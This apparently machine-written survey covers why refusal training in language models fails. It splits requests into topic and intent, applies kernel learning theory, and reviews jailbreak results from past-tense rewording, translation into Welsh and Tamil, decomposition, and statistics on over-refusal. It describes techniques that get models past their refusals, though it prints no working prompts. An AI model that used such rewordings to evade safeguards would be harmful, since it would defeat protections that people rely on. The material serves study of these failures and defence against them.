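# Treating harmful requests as a topic combined with an intent

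## What it means to split a request into topic and intent

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on huge collections of text, some of which would help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore train the models to refuse harmful requests, but this training doesn't always work. Models sometimes answer a harmful request after someone rewords it, translates it or splits it into smaller tasks, and they also refuse some harmless questions that touch on a dangerous subject. Both faults might arise because a harmful request combines a topic, such as explosives, with an intent, such as finding out how to make them, and neither part is harmful alone.

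| | a bomb | a candle |
|---|---|---|
| **how to make** | harmful | harmless |
| **how to detect** | harmless | harmless |

Of the four combinations of "make" or "detect" with "bomb" or "candle", only making a bomb is harmful. A filter that blocks "bomb" also blocks an airport screener's request, and a filter that blocks "make" also blocks a candle maker's, so harmfulness depends on the combination of topic and intent. Statisticians call this an interaction. To measure it, we take a model's refusal rate for each combination and compute make-bomb minus make-candle minus detect-bomb plus detect-candle. A model that refuses only the harmful combination scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A model that refuses everything about bombs scores 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, although the two models look equally safe on a test that contains only harmful requests.

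*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents (models that can use tools such as web search), applies the same kind of contrast to existing test prompts. GPT-4o marks the phrases for the topic and the requested operation, along with a modifier that makes the request more specific. It then writes the seven other versions of the prompt, in which one or more of these parts is neutral or missing. Only 147 of the 296 prompts, about half, had all three parts. Most of the rest were requests for copyrighted text or depended on extra context.

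### Topic, task, purpose and framing

The *topic* of a request is its subject matter: explosives, medicines, locks. The *task* is what the request asks the model to do or deliver on that topic, such as explain how to make something, explain how to detect it, or summarise an article about it. The *purpose* is what the user wants the answer for, which the request may state, imply or hide. *Framing* covers whatever can change in the presentation while topic and task stay put: a story, a tense, another language, a claimed profession. (A claimed profession is an awkward case, since it usually hints at a purpose as well.)

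*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark that separates topic from intent most carefully. It sorts requests by seven harm domains, such as hazardous substances or fraud, and separately by six task types, such as explanation, planning or troubleshooting. It contains 115 sets of seven prompts. Each set keeps the same domain and task type and has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of a request, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous one.

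In this literature, "intent" can mean the task requested, the purpose behind it, or both. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which is about training safety classifiers, includes an instruction to work out what the user is literally asking for, then the underlying goal, and then write a single line headed "Intent". Two pairs of examples in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, show why the difference between task and purpose matters. The first pair keeps the topic but changes the task. Asking which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed is mostly fine, but asking for detailed instructions for making such gases is not. The second pair changes only the purpose. Asking how to whittle a knife is fine, but asking how to do so in order to kill one's sister is not.

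A reader who understands the words of a request can always identify the task. The purpose is clear in the knife example only because the user stated it, and a user with a bad purpose has good reason not to. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what people say about their intentions. It suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the reply that works best as a policy for all of them.

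People disagree about how much weight a stated purpose deserves. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) wrote two requests for identical actions on a company's cloud storage, with different preambles. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues consider this a defect. Since nobody can reliably deduce a user's true intent from the request, they would judge the technical content and ignore the preamble. Anthropic holds that an unverified reason still changes the odds that a request is benign, and shifts some of the responsibility onto a user who lies. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report a similar pair of requests from inside OpenAI. The company's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting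 a firework material, but flatly refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same figures.

Where a source does not separate task from purpose, *intent* is the word for the two together.

### Other ways to cut a request

Researchers split requests differently depending on the problem they are trying to solve. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani et al., 2026) treats a prompt as a goal plus a framing, in order to catch attackers who keep a harmful goal but change its framing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) studies over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and separates the harmless events in a harmful request (getting into a filing cabinet, taking out documents) from the wording that makes it a burglary. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests agents and splits an instruction into a capability, such as adding rows to a database,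 and the concrete values it acts on. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) removes the harmful words from a prompt, translates the remaining template, and refills the gaps in the new language.

| Source | Parts of a request | Nearest terms |
|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues | harm domain; task type; prompt intent | topic; task; purpose |
| *Before Retrieval Begins* | domain phrase; requested operation; specificity modifier | topic; task; a detail of the task |
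| Farzam and colleagues | goal; framing | topic and task together; framing |
| Kothamasu and colleagues | capability; concrete values | task; topic, down to the named file or account |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | template; filled-in words | task and some framing; mostly topic |
| Xue and colleagues | harmless events; harmful wording | topic and part of the task; the rest of the task, or the purpose |

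The two-by-two table fits only loosely in places. Neuwinger and colleagues describe the template and the extracted words as harmless when taken separately, which is very close to the table. But when they refilled templates with harmless words and showed the results to safety experts fluent in the languages, the experts agreed with only 65% of the "benign" labels, against 91% of the "harmful" ones. The refilled requests often still read as harmful. One likely reason is that some tasks sound suspicious whatever the topic. For example, a request for help stealing something sounds bad almost regardless of what is being stolen.

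### Refusal training and its failures

Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the version that Xue and colleagues set out, the developer pairs each harmful request with a refusal and each harmless request with a helpful answer, then adjusts the model to reduce

loss = α × (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests with answers).

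The loss on an example is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of refusing relative to helping. Other versions use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. The formula doesn't mark which words are the topic and which are the task, or identify their combination as the reason for refusing. Any feature that distinguishes the two sets of examples will lower the loss, including harmless phrases that often appear in the harmful requests (Xue and colleagues call these refusal triggers).

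The trained models then go wrong in several ways. One is that rewording a request can change whether a model answers it safely. Uppaal and colleagues gave 20 models five wordings of each ambiguous request, and in 25% of the sets a model answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. In another 21%, every answer was unsafe. These requests were deliberately borderline, so the rates are probably lower for blunt ones.

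Translation has a more mixed effect, which varies by model. Neuwinger and colleagues started from 200 harmful English requests and produced variants in 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, gave unsafe answers to none of the English originals but to 13.7% of the translated variants. The rate for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5% on both.

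Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless. Kothamasu and colleagues found that leading agents often refuse whole harmful tasks but refuse the pieces far less often.

Over-refusal is the opposite fault. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B almost never gave an unsafe answer, but it refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts in one test set and 45.1% in the other. The true rates may be lower, given the experts' doubts about those "benign" labels. Qwen3.5-27B was about as safe but refused only 3.5% and 17.0% of the same prompts, so a model can be that safe without heavy over-refusal. Sentence form, which is separate from topic and task, also seems to affect refusals. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports a 100% refusal rate for harmful requests phrased as commands and a 25% rate for benign requests phrased as commands.

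Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, put the two faults in their own two-by-two grid of wording (risky or safe) and outcome (harmful or harmless). Safe wording with a harmful outcome produces jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, while risky wording with a harmless outcome produces over-refusal.

Explanations of the jailbreaks usually start with what *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) called mismatched generalization. A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so the model can follow a request in a form that its safety training didn't cover, such as a translation or a swapped synonym. This explanation identifies a gap in the training data but not which step inside the model fails to generalize to these forms.

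### Recognition, combination and action

A model that answers a disguised request for bomb-making instructions may have failed in one of three ways. In a *recognition failure*, it doesn't identify the topic or the task from the wording. In a *combination failure*, it identifies "bomb" and "make" but doesn't register that together they are harmful. In an *action failure*, it registers the harm and answers anyway. The same kinds of failure can make a model refuse harmless requests. It can misread a programmer's question about killing a process, treat "detect" plus "bomb" as harmful, or register that a request is harmless and still refuse it.

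Complete recognition failure is less common than it might seem, because a model that returns usable instructions must have recovered the topic and the task by the time it wrote the answer. It may have recovered them too late, or in a form that refusal does not depend on. Decomposition is a different case, because a model that sees only one piece of the request has no harmful combination to recognise.

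Counting refusals does not distinguish between these failures. Uppaal and colleagues took the ambiguous requests that a model had answered unsafely, showed it each one afresh and asked whether the right strategy was a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal. If the model chose a full answer, they counted a detection failure, which covers failures of both recognition and combination. If it chose a limited answer or a refusal, they counted an execution failure, which is close to action failure. Both were common, though execution failures were the more common kind for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The test is indirect, because a model may detect a danger when asked about it but miss it while answering the request.

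### Looking inside the model

More direct evidence comes from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The model breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an *activation*, a list of numbers that defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A *direction* is a line through that space along which a property such as harmfulness varies. The common way to find one is by subtraction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, averages the last-token activations in each group, subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one, and scales the result to length one. But the two groups come from different collections and differ in subject and style as well as in harm, so the resulting direction can reflect all three differences.

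A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test what information they contain. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a probe for ten categories of harm, trained on 10,583 harmful prompts. Its average score was 0.937, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and fell to 0.497 with shuffled labels. The score was 0.903 at the first block of layers, which suggests that much of the category can be identified from vocabulary alone. These results show that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

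*Steering* tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, or removes the direction, and checks whether the behaviour changes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT and concludes that the directions mostly track the reason given in a refusal, and that this reason is separable from the topic. Steering needs controls because almost any change to the activations can change how the model responds to a borderline prompt. *Mood Matters* gives this as the likely reason for an average 18% of flips into refusal among harmful prompts not phrased as commands.

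Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these tools in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* and found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place, as we would expect to see inside the model in an action failure.

### A strong claim and a weak claim

The strong claim is that models represent topic and intent separately, and that refusal training fails because of how it uses those representations. The weak claim is that the split is a useful way to describe requests and build tests, whether or not models separate the two internally.

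Either half of the strong claim could be false. A model might store whole dangerous phrases instead of separate parts. Or it might have the parts but fail for another reason, such as the form of the sentence or a weak link between registering harm and refusing. Even cleanly separated parts may be combined incorrectly, as Lippl and Stachenfeld show for kernel models in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024). Kernel models are simple learners whose output for a new case depends on its similarity to the training cases.

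The weak claim requires only that people can split requests consistently. The four annotators who checked Uppaal and colleagues' prompts accepted every topic and task label, although an earlier filter had already removed examples on which two AI models disagreed. Half of the prompts in *Before Retrieval Begins* could not be split this way, which counts against this claim, at least as a description of all harmful requests.

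An experiment could distinguish the two claims by replacing a model's internal signal for "make" with its signal for "detect" while leaving "bomb" unchanged. If the strong claim is right, this should turn a refusal into an answer, a result the weak claim doesn't imply.

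## What learning theory predicts for unseen combinations

Refusal training can include only some of the possible combinations of topic and task. The training data might show a model refusing requests about making bombs and answering requests about making candles, but include nothing about detecting bombs. The model still has to respond when an airport screener asks how to detect one. Learning theorists call this problem compositional generalization, which means responding correctly to a new combination of familiar parts.

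*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* answers its title question exactly for kernel models, which score a new case by its similarity to the training cases. The theory isn't specific to refusal, but it makes definite predictions, some of which look much like the faults of refusal training.

### How a kernel model scores a new request

Training assigns every example a weight, and a kernel model's score for an input x is

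f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ),

where a₁ to aₙ are the weights and K measures the similarity of two inputs. Training changes the weights but never K. For refusal, a positive score can stand for refusing and a negative score for complying.

Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation *compositionally structured* if K depends only on how many parts two inputs have in common. For requests with one task and one topic, K has three possible values: K₂ for identical requests, K₁ for requests that share one part, and K₀ for requests that share nothing. "Make a bomb" is as similar to "make a candle" as to "detect a bomb", and a grenade is no more like a bomb than a candle is. This assumption is deliberately unrealistic. The model can generalize only through shared parts, which Lippl and Stachenfeld regard as the best case for compositional generalization.

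Their Theorem 4.2 states that such a model always adds up one value for each part of the input, plus one for each combination of parts that also occurs together in some training example. With two parts, this gives

- for a pair in the training data: f₁(task) + f₂(topic) + f₁₂(task, topic)
- for any other pair: f₁(task) + f₂(topic).

To prove the two-part case, suppose "detect a bomb" is missing from the training data. Every training example then shares its task, its topic, or neither with that request. Each example adds its weight times K₀ to the score, and those that share a part also add their weight times (K₁ − K₀). This extra amount depends only on the task for the "detect" examples and only on the topic for the "bomb" examples, so no part of the score depends on the specific pair. If "detect a bomb" had been a training example, it would also have added its weight times (K₂ − 2K₁ + K₀),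 which is the f₁₂ term.

A kernel model can memorize any labels for its training pairs, as long as its representation encodes pairs at all, but what it memorizes about one pair doesn't help it label another.

### The bomb and the candle

The simplest version is the purely additive one, where f₁₂ is zero for every pair. Let refusing be +1 and complying be −1, and train on three of the four cells:

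- make + bomb = 1
- make + candle = −1
- detect + candle = −1

Here each word stands for the score that the model gives it. Subtracting the second line from the first gives bomb − candle = 2. Subtracting the third from the second gives make − detect = 0, so the two tasks have equal scores. The missing cell follows:

detect + bomb = (make + bomb) − (make + candle) + (detect + candle) = 1 − (−1) + (−1) = 1.

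The model over-refuses when asked to help detect a bomb. Two rules fit its training data equally well, "refuse anything about bombs" and "refuse only requests to make bombs". Because the model adds the separate effects of topic and intent, it learns the broader rule.

Now train on the three harmless cells instead:

make + bomb = (make + candle) − (detect + candle) + (detect + bomb) = −1 − (−1) + (−1) = −1.

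The model complies with the harmful request. That is hardly surprising, since it has never seen a refusal. The result changes if we swap the candle for a second dangerous topic, such as poison, and train the model to refuse "make poison" and answer "detect poison" and "detect a bomb":

make + bomb = (make + poison) − (detect + poison) + (detect + bomb) = 1 − (−1) + (−1) = 1.

This time addition gives the right answer. The model learns from the poison pair that "make" should score higher than "detect", and it applies the same difference to bombs. Whether an additive model refuses correctly therefore depends heavily on which cells its developers filled in.

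### What a sum can and cannot represent

An additive model with a threshold can represent the rule "refuse if the topic is dangerous and the task is harmful", even though harmfulness depends on the combination. For example, "make" and "bomb" could each score 1, "detect" and "candle" could each score 0, and the model could refuse when the total exceeds 1.5. Make-bomb totals 2, make-candle and detect-bomb each total 1, and detect-candle totals 0, so the model refuses only make-bomb.

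An additive model can also learn this from data. Fitted by least squares to all four cells, it gives make-bomb a score of +0.5, make-candle and detect-bomb −0.5 each, and detect-candle −1.5. None of these scores equals its label of +1 or −1, but all have the correct sign, and refusal depends only on the sign. The interaction between the scores is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, while the interaction between the resulting refusals is 1. Because the threshold can create an interaction, a perfect interaction in refusal rates doesn't prove that a model represents the combination internally.

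Other patterns of harm are out of reach:

| | a bomb | a smoke alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **how to make** | harmful | harmless |
| **how to disable** | harmless | harmful |

(Plenty of people silence a smoke alarm for innocent reasons, so imagine that the alarm is in somebody else's building.) The harmful cells lie on a diagonal. Suppose that some set of scores and a threshold t got all four right. Then

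- make + bomb > t and disable + alarm > t, so make + bomb + disable + alarm > 2t
- disable + bomb ≤ t and make + alarm ≤ t, so make + bomb + disable + alarm ≤ 2t.

The same total would have to be both above 2t and not above it, so no choice of scores works, however much training data there is.

This pattern is called exclusive or, and Lippl and Stachenfeld list it among the tasks on which their kernel models cannot generalize, though the models can generalize on "and" and "or". A kernel model with an f₁₂ term could memorize all four cells, but this wouldn't help it with a fifth. An additive model trained on three of these cells can be badly wrong about the fourth. If it learns to refuse "make a bomb" and "disable a smoke alarm" (+1 each) and to answer "make a smoke alarm" (−1), it scores "disable a bomb" as 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3, three times the score of the bomb-making request.

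### Memorization leak

A kernel model can make errors even on tasks that addition can solve. One reason is what Lippl and Stachenfeld call a *memorization leak*. Of all the weights that fit the training data, the usual training methods find those with the smallest sum of squares, which favours many small weights over a few large ones. As a result, some of the score for each training pair ends up in f₁₂, even when f₁ + f₂ could have produced all of it. An unseen pair has no f₁₂, so its score lacks that part.

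The size of the loss depends on how strongly the representation encodes single parts compared with pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld measure this by the *salience* S of a single part. For two parts, S runs from 0, where the representation encodes only whole pairs and the model is a lookup table, to 0.5, where it encodes only the parts and the model is purely additive.

A model trained to refuse "explain how to build a bomb" (+1) and to answer "explain how to build a candle" (−1) should also refuse a request to troubleshoot a bomb, a task that was absent from training. It does, but with a score of S/(1 − S) instead of 1, which is 0.67 when S is 0.4 and 0.25 when S is 0.2.

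A low positive score still produces a refusal, but probably a fragile one. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) assumes that random variation in the input is more likely to flip a decision when the score is near the boundary. On that assumption, a paraphrase that barely changes the score of the trained request could undo the refusal of the untrained one.

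Broader coverage reduces the leak. For a task in which the model must add two hidden numbers, Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that its answers to unseen pairs shrink by the factor

pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where p is the number of values that appear in training alongside every possible partner. With S at 0.4, the factor is 0.67 when p is 1 and 0.89 when p is 4.

### Shortcut bias

The other failure is *shortcut bias*, in which the model relies on one part that predicts most of the training labels and memorizes the exceptions. Lippl and Stachenfeld demonstrate it on a task with three parts, where a context determines which of two features gives the right answer. In the hardest version, they leave out every combination in which the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1. Leaving these out means that the context alone predicts the answer for two-thirds of the training data,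 but that prediction is always wrong on the omitted combinations.

The kernel models got either all or none of the omitted combinations right, depending on how strongly they encoded pairs compared with single parts. In an easier version that omitted fewer combinations, the context predicted only 9/16 of the training data, and far more of the models succeeded.

In refusal training, the shortcut could be a topic. Suppose two-thirds of the training requests about explosives deserve a refusal. A model can learn to treat the topic as dangerous and memorize the remaining third as exceptions, perhaps questions about mining and history. It then fits its training data perfectly but still refuses a new question about clearing old landmines.

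A shortcut can also help. In the first bomb-and-candle example, "refuse to make, agree to detect" is correct for two of the three training pairs and favours answering the bomb-detection request. For a training set with this layout, and zero similarity between requests that share no part, Lippl and Stachenfeld's formula gives detect-bomb a score of 2S²/(1 − 2S²). The score is 1 in the purely additive case and 0.47 when S is 0.4. It stays above zero for every S above zero, so the over-refusal weakens but never disappears.

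### Tests in deep networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld checked these results in three kinds of image network: convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers. Each input joined several pictures, and each picture's category was one part. The pictures were handwritten digits for the convolutional networks and small photographs for the other two. Training sets ranged from 20,000 to 40,000 samples, and they repeated each experiment ten times with the categories reassigned at random.

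These networks could in principle combine the parts in any way, but they mostly added them. On the context task, a sum over the parts and combinations seen in training generally accounted for more than 95% of the variance in the convolutional networks' responses, though less when the digits were close together or overlapping. The memorization leak appeared on the addition task, where answers to unseen pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor. Larger training sets mostly reduced this error. All three kinds of network relied on the shortcut, scoring worse than chance on the hardest version of the context task and better than chance on the easier ones.

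The theory predicted exact numbers less well. The convolutional networks' salience changed substantially during training, which cannot happen in a true kernel model, and the size of their errors didn't follow the formula. Lippl and Stachenfeld also examined 1,800 models that other researchers had trained to separate the shape, position and other properties of simple drawings. Salience did not predict how well these models generalized.

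One of their experiments used a task that goes beyond addition, judging whether two items belong to the same hidden group. This task has the same structure as the bomb and smoke alarm table. Small networks that started with large weights behaved like kernel models and failed. Networks that started with tiny weights generalized correctly, because they had to change their internal features a great deal during training. The diagonal is therefore a limit on kernel models, but not on neural networks in general.

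### How far this carries over to language models

Whether any of this applies to refusal depends partly on how much fine-tuning changes a language model's internal features. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) defines kernel behaviour by two conditions. Each training step must change the output almost linearly in the weights, and the gradients, which serve as features, must stay close to their values before fine-tuning. In experiments on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often, but not always, met these conditions when the task was phrased as filling in a blank.

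Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty for moving away from the original weights and prove a bound on how far the fine-tuned model can then drift from its linear approximation. This guarantee does not cover models trained without such a penalty.

Cheng and Lippl ran the closest test in language models, extending the kernel theory to rules with exceptions. They fine-tuned small Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 models, with up to about 4 billion parameters, on made-up rankings of nine sports teams or poker hands. The models learned that each team beats the next one down, and that team 6 beats team 4 as the one exception to the ranking. The theory predicts that learning the exception can distort the whole ranking, and a model may wrongly favour team 7 over team 3 even though neither team is part of the exception.

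The language models made this kind of mistake. Their comparisons between teams on the same side of the exception were generally better than chance, while comparisons across it were unreliable and sometimes systematically backwards. The results matched the theory most closely when Cheng and Lippl trained only the final layer, which is unsurprising because that procedure is nearly a kernel model. Full fine-tuning showed the same broad pattern. The theory could not explain the effect of prior knowledge or of the number of dimensions in low-rank fine-tuning, a less computationally demanding method that restricts how the weights can change.

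For refusal, the most serious gap in the theory is probably prior knowledge. A large language model has read a great deal about bombs before refusal training begins, and it may already have a feature for "instructions for building a weapon". Refusal training would then only have to connect that feature to refusing. The feature would act as a single part, so the limits of addition would no longer matter. Scale may also help, since *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that increasing data and model size alone can produce correct generalization to new combinations.

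Real requests also have more than two parts. When someone puts a bomb-making request inside a story, the three-part version of the theorem adds scores for "make", "bomb" and "story", and for any pair that occurred together in training. If the training data include a plain request to make a bomb, the score for the pair "make" and "bomb" still applies inside the story, so the refusal has more support than a two-part sum would give it. But if nearly all the stories in training were harmless, the score for "story" will push towards complying.

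### Predictions for refusal

If refusal training behaves at all like a kernel model, a language model that sees dangerous topics only in refused requests during training should also refuse harmless questions about those topics. Xue and colleagues measured similar over-refusal after fine-tuning. Adding harmless questions about some dangerous topics should also reduce over-refusal on topics the new examples never mention, as the bomb and poison arithmetic suggests. A model that only memorized the new examples would improve only on the topics they covered.

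Framing should affect refusals even when a model has correctly identified the topic and the task. A framing, such as a story, a translation or a particular tense, should lower the refusal rate for harmful requests if it was rare in refused training requests but common in answered ones.

Diagonal cases would be an especially good test. A model that adds a task score to a topic score must get at least one cell of the bomb and smoke alarm table wrong. If language models get all four cells right for devices that were absent from their refusal training, they are doing more than adding the two scores.

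If a model adds separate contributions from topic and intent, that should also be detectable internally. Replacing "make" with "detect" should change the refusal signal by the same amount for a bomb as for a candle, at least before any threshold is applied. If the model has a feature for the dangerous combination, the change should be much larger for the bomb. This is one reason to trace a bomb-detection request step by step, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

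Separate representations of topic and task make the parts easy to recognise, but they should not be enough for correct refusal. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that if a representation is a sum of one vector per part, and those vectors are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier needs only two combinations per value to identify the parts in all the rest. With ten tasks and ten topics, that is 20 pairs out of 100. Redhardt and colleagues found that when networks generalize to new combinations, a linear readout can recover the parts from their activations. But a network can have recoverable parts and still fail to generalize. The additive model in the bomb and candle example has perfectly separate parts from the start, yet it refuses the airport screener. In a language model, the same failure would lie in how the model combines the parts,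 so a probe that identified "detect" and "bomb" without error would not reveal it.

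## Tests that change the wording, the language or the task

The most direct way to test these predictions is to change only one thing about a request and see whether the model still refuses. Researchers have done this with the wording of a request, its language and its task. Most report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer, and most use another model, called the judge, to decide which answers count as harmful.

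### A change of tense

The best-known test of wording comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past, tried 20 rewrites of each, and counted a success if any of the 20 drew a harmful answer. Then they repeated the test with questions about the future. These are the results for four of the models, with GPT-4 as the judge:

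| Model | Direct request | Future tense, 20 tries | Past tense, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |

Some of the rise could come from repetition alone, because a model with 20 chances to slip will slip more often. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the arithmetic. If every try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

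1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1% and K at 20, the result is 18%, far below 88%. GPT-4o also gave harmful answers to 57% of the requests on the first past-tense try, so tense itself has a large effect. Repetition still matters. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Meta's older Llama 2 model 100 times without changing the wording, and a judge based on Qwen3 found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

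For most models, the past-tense rewrites worked nearly every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that harassing or sexual requests tend to contain words that mark them as harmful in any tense. If that is right, the models refused those requests largely because of their vocabulary, and had no equally reliable way to recognize a harmful task.

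Fine-tuning easily closed the gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations mixed with 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When the rewrites made up 2% of the mixture, the success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and at 5% it fell to zero. But the model also refused more harmless requests on matching topics, rising from 3% before fine-tuning to 22% at the 5% mixture and 61% at the 30% mixture.

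An additive model would behave in much this way. Training it to refuse past-tense questions about dangerous topics raises the scores of both the tense and the topics, and harmless questions on those topics inherit the increase. (A higher share of refusals in the training data could also make a model more cautious about everything, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.)

More recent models still show the weakness, to varying degrees. OpenAI (2025) tested its own models and Anthropic's on 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 generally resisted the disguises but were most vulnerable to the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more consistently vulnerable. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *PAST2HARM*, tried the same rewrites on image generators and again found that the past tense worked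 better than the future.

Some kinds of rewording now rarely work on leading text models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that a single persuasive rewrite succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Claude Fable 5.1. That test used persuasion, so it doesn't show whether the past-tense gap has closed.

Paraphrases can change a model's decision even when they aren't designed as attacks. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, used 300 requests that ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful across ten sensitive topics, with two paraphrases of each request. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 behaved consistently across the versions 87–89% of the time, and GPT-5.2 75% of the time. Some of the inconsistency is probably chance, since a model can also reply differently to identical text.

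### Whether a change of tense changes the task

In some cases the past-tense question is clearly a different request, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat it as the same request in different words. One of the examples they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo turns an order to write a social media post encouraging dangerous behaviour into a question about how people have encouraged it, which changes the task from writing propaganda to describing it. Even when the original is an order to write a tutorial, the past-tense version is a request for an account of what people did, which could be a paragraph of history or a full recipe.

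The future-tense rewrites were questions too, so turning an order into a question can't be the whole explanation. But only the past-tense rewrites suggest a request for a history lesson, which is a different task, and the future-tense results don't control for that change.

In some cases, the reply shows whether asking about the past changed what the user got. In one of OpenAI's examples, Claude Opus 4 answers a question about how people promoted racism in the past by listing segregation laws, pseudoscience and propaganda, much as a school textbook would. OpenAI counts this as a failure, but it looks more like a correct answer to a different question. In another example, OpenAI's o4-mini answers a question about how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors with detailed methods that a dishonest owner could copy today, so the user got the same help that a question about the present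 would have sought.

Failures by OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, are harder to classify. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured attack success rates of 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, but some replies were of little use to an attacker, such as general advice on writing an article when the original request was for the article itself. In successful attacks, according to summaries of their reasoning, the models flagged the question as possibly harmful but answered it because it was historical. That could be an action failure, or a combination failure if the models wrongly concluded that the historical setting removed the harm.

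A usable answer rules out a complete recognition failure. If the task stayed the same, a rewording test can also show that refusal depends on something other than topic and task, but not where in the model that dependence arises.

### A change of language

Translation is a cleaner test than tense, because a good translation doesn't change the topic, the task or the purpose. Failures under translation are also harder to explain by topic and intent alone. If a model refuses because of a particular combination of the two, it should refuse that combination in every language it understands. When it doesn't, it may recognise the topic or the task poorly in that language, or the language itself may push it towards complying, as an unfamiliar framing can in an additive model.

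Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, compared harmful requests in English, Welsh and Tamil. Welsh makes up 0.012% of a web crawl that developers widely use for training, and Tamil 0.047%, against 43% for English. The success rates for plain text were:

| Model | English | Welsh | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 18% | 28% |
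| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 6% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The standard errors for Welsh and Tamil reach six percentage points, so small differences mean little. Where the differences were larger, GPT-4o did worst in Welsh, while GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku did worst in Tamil. A shortage of training text can't fully explain this, because Welsh is rarer than Tamil in the crawl. The 60-language test by Neuwinger and colleagues also had mixed results, with translation making one model less safe and another safer.

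Broomfield and colleagues also tried asking for the *reply* in Welsh. This succeeded 84% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 11% of the time on Claude 3 Opus. Those prompts also suggested how the reply should begin, and the comparison includes no plain English reply, so we can't tell how much of the effect was due to Welsh.

A safe result in Welsh may only mean that the model didn't understand the question. Broomfield and colleagues found that the models properly understood just 44.8% of the translated text instructions. OpenAI likewise concluded that the Claude 4 models' resistance to requests in languages such as Guarani apparently came from poor comprehension. This is a recognition failure that happens to be safe, and models may become less safe as they get better at the language.

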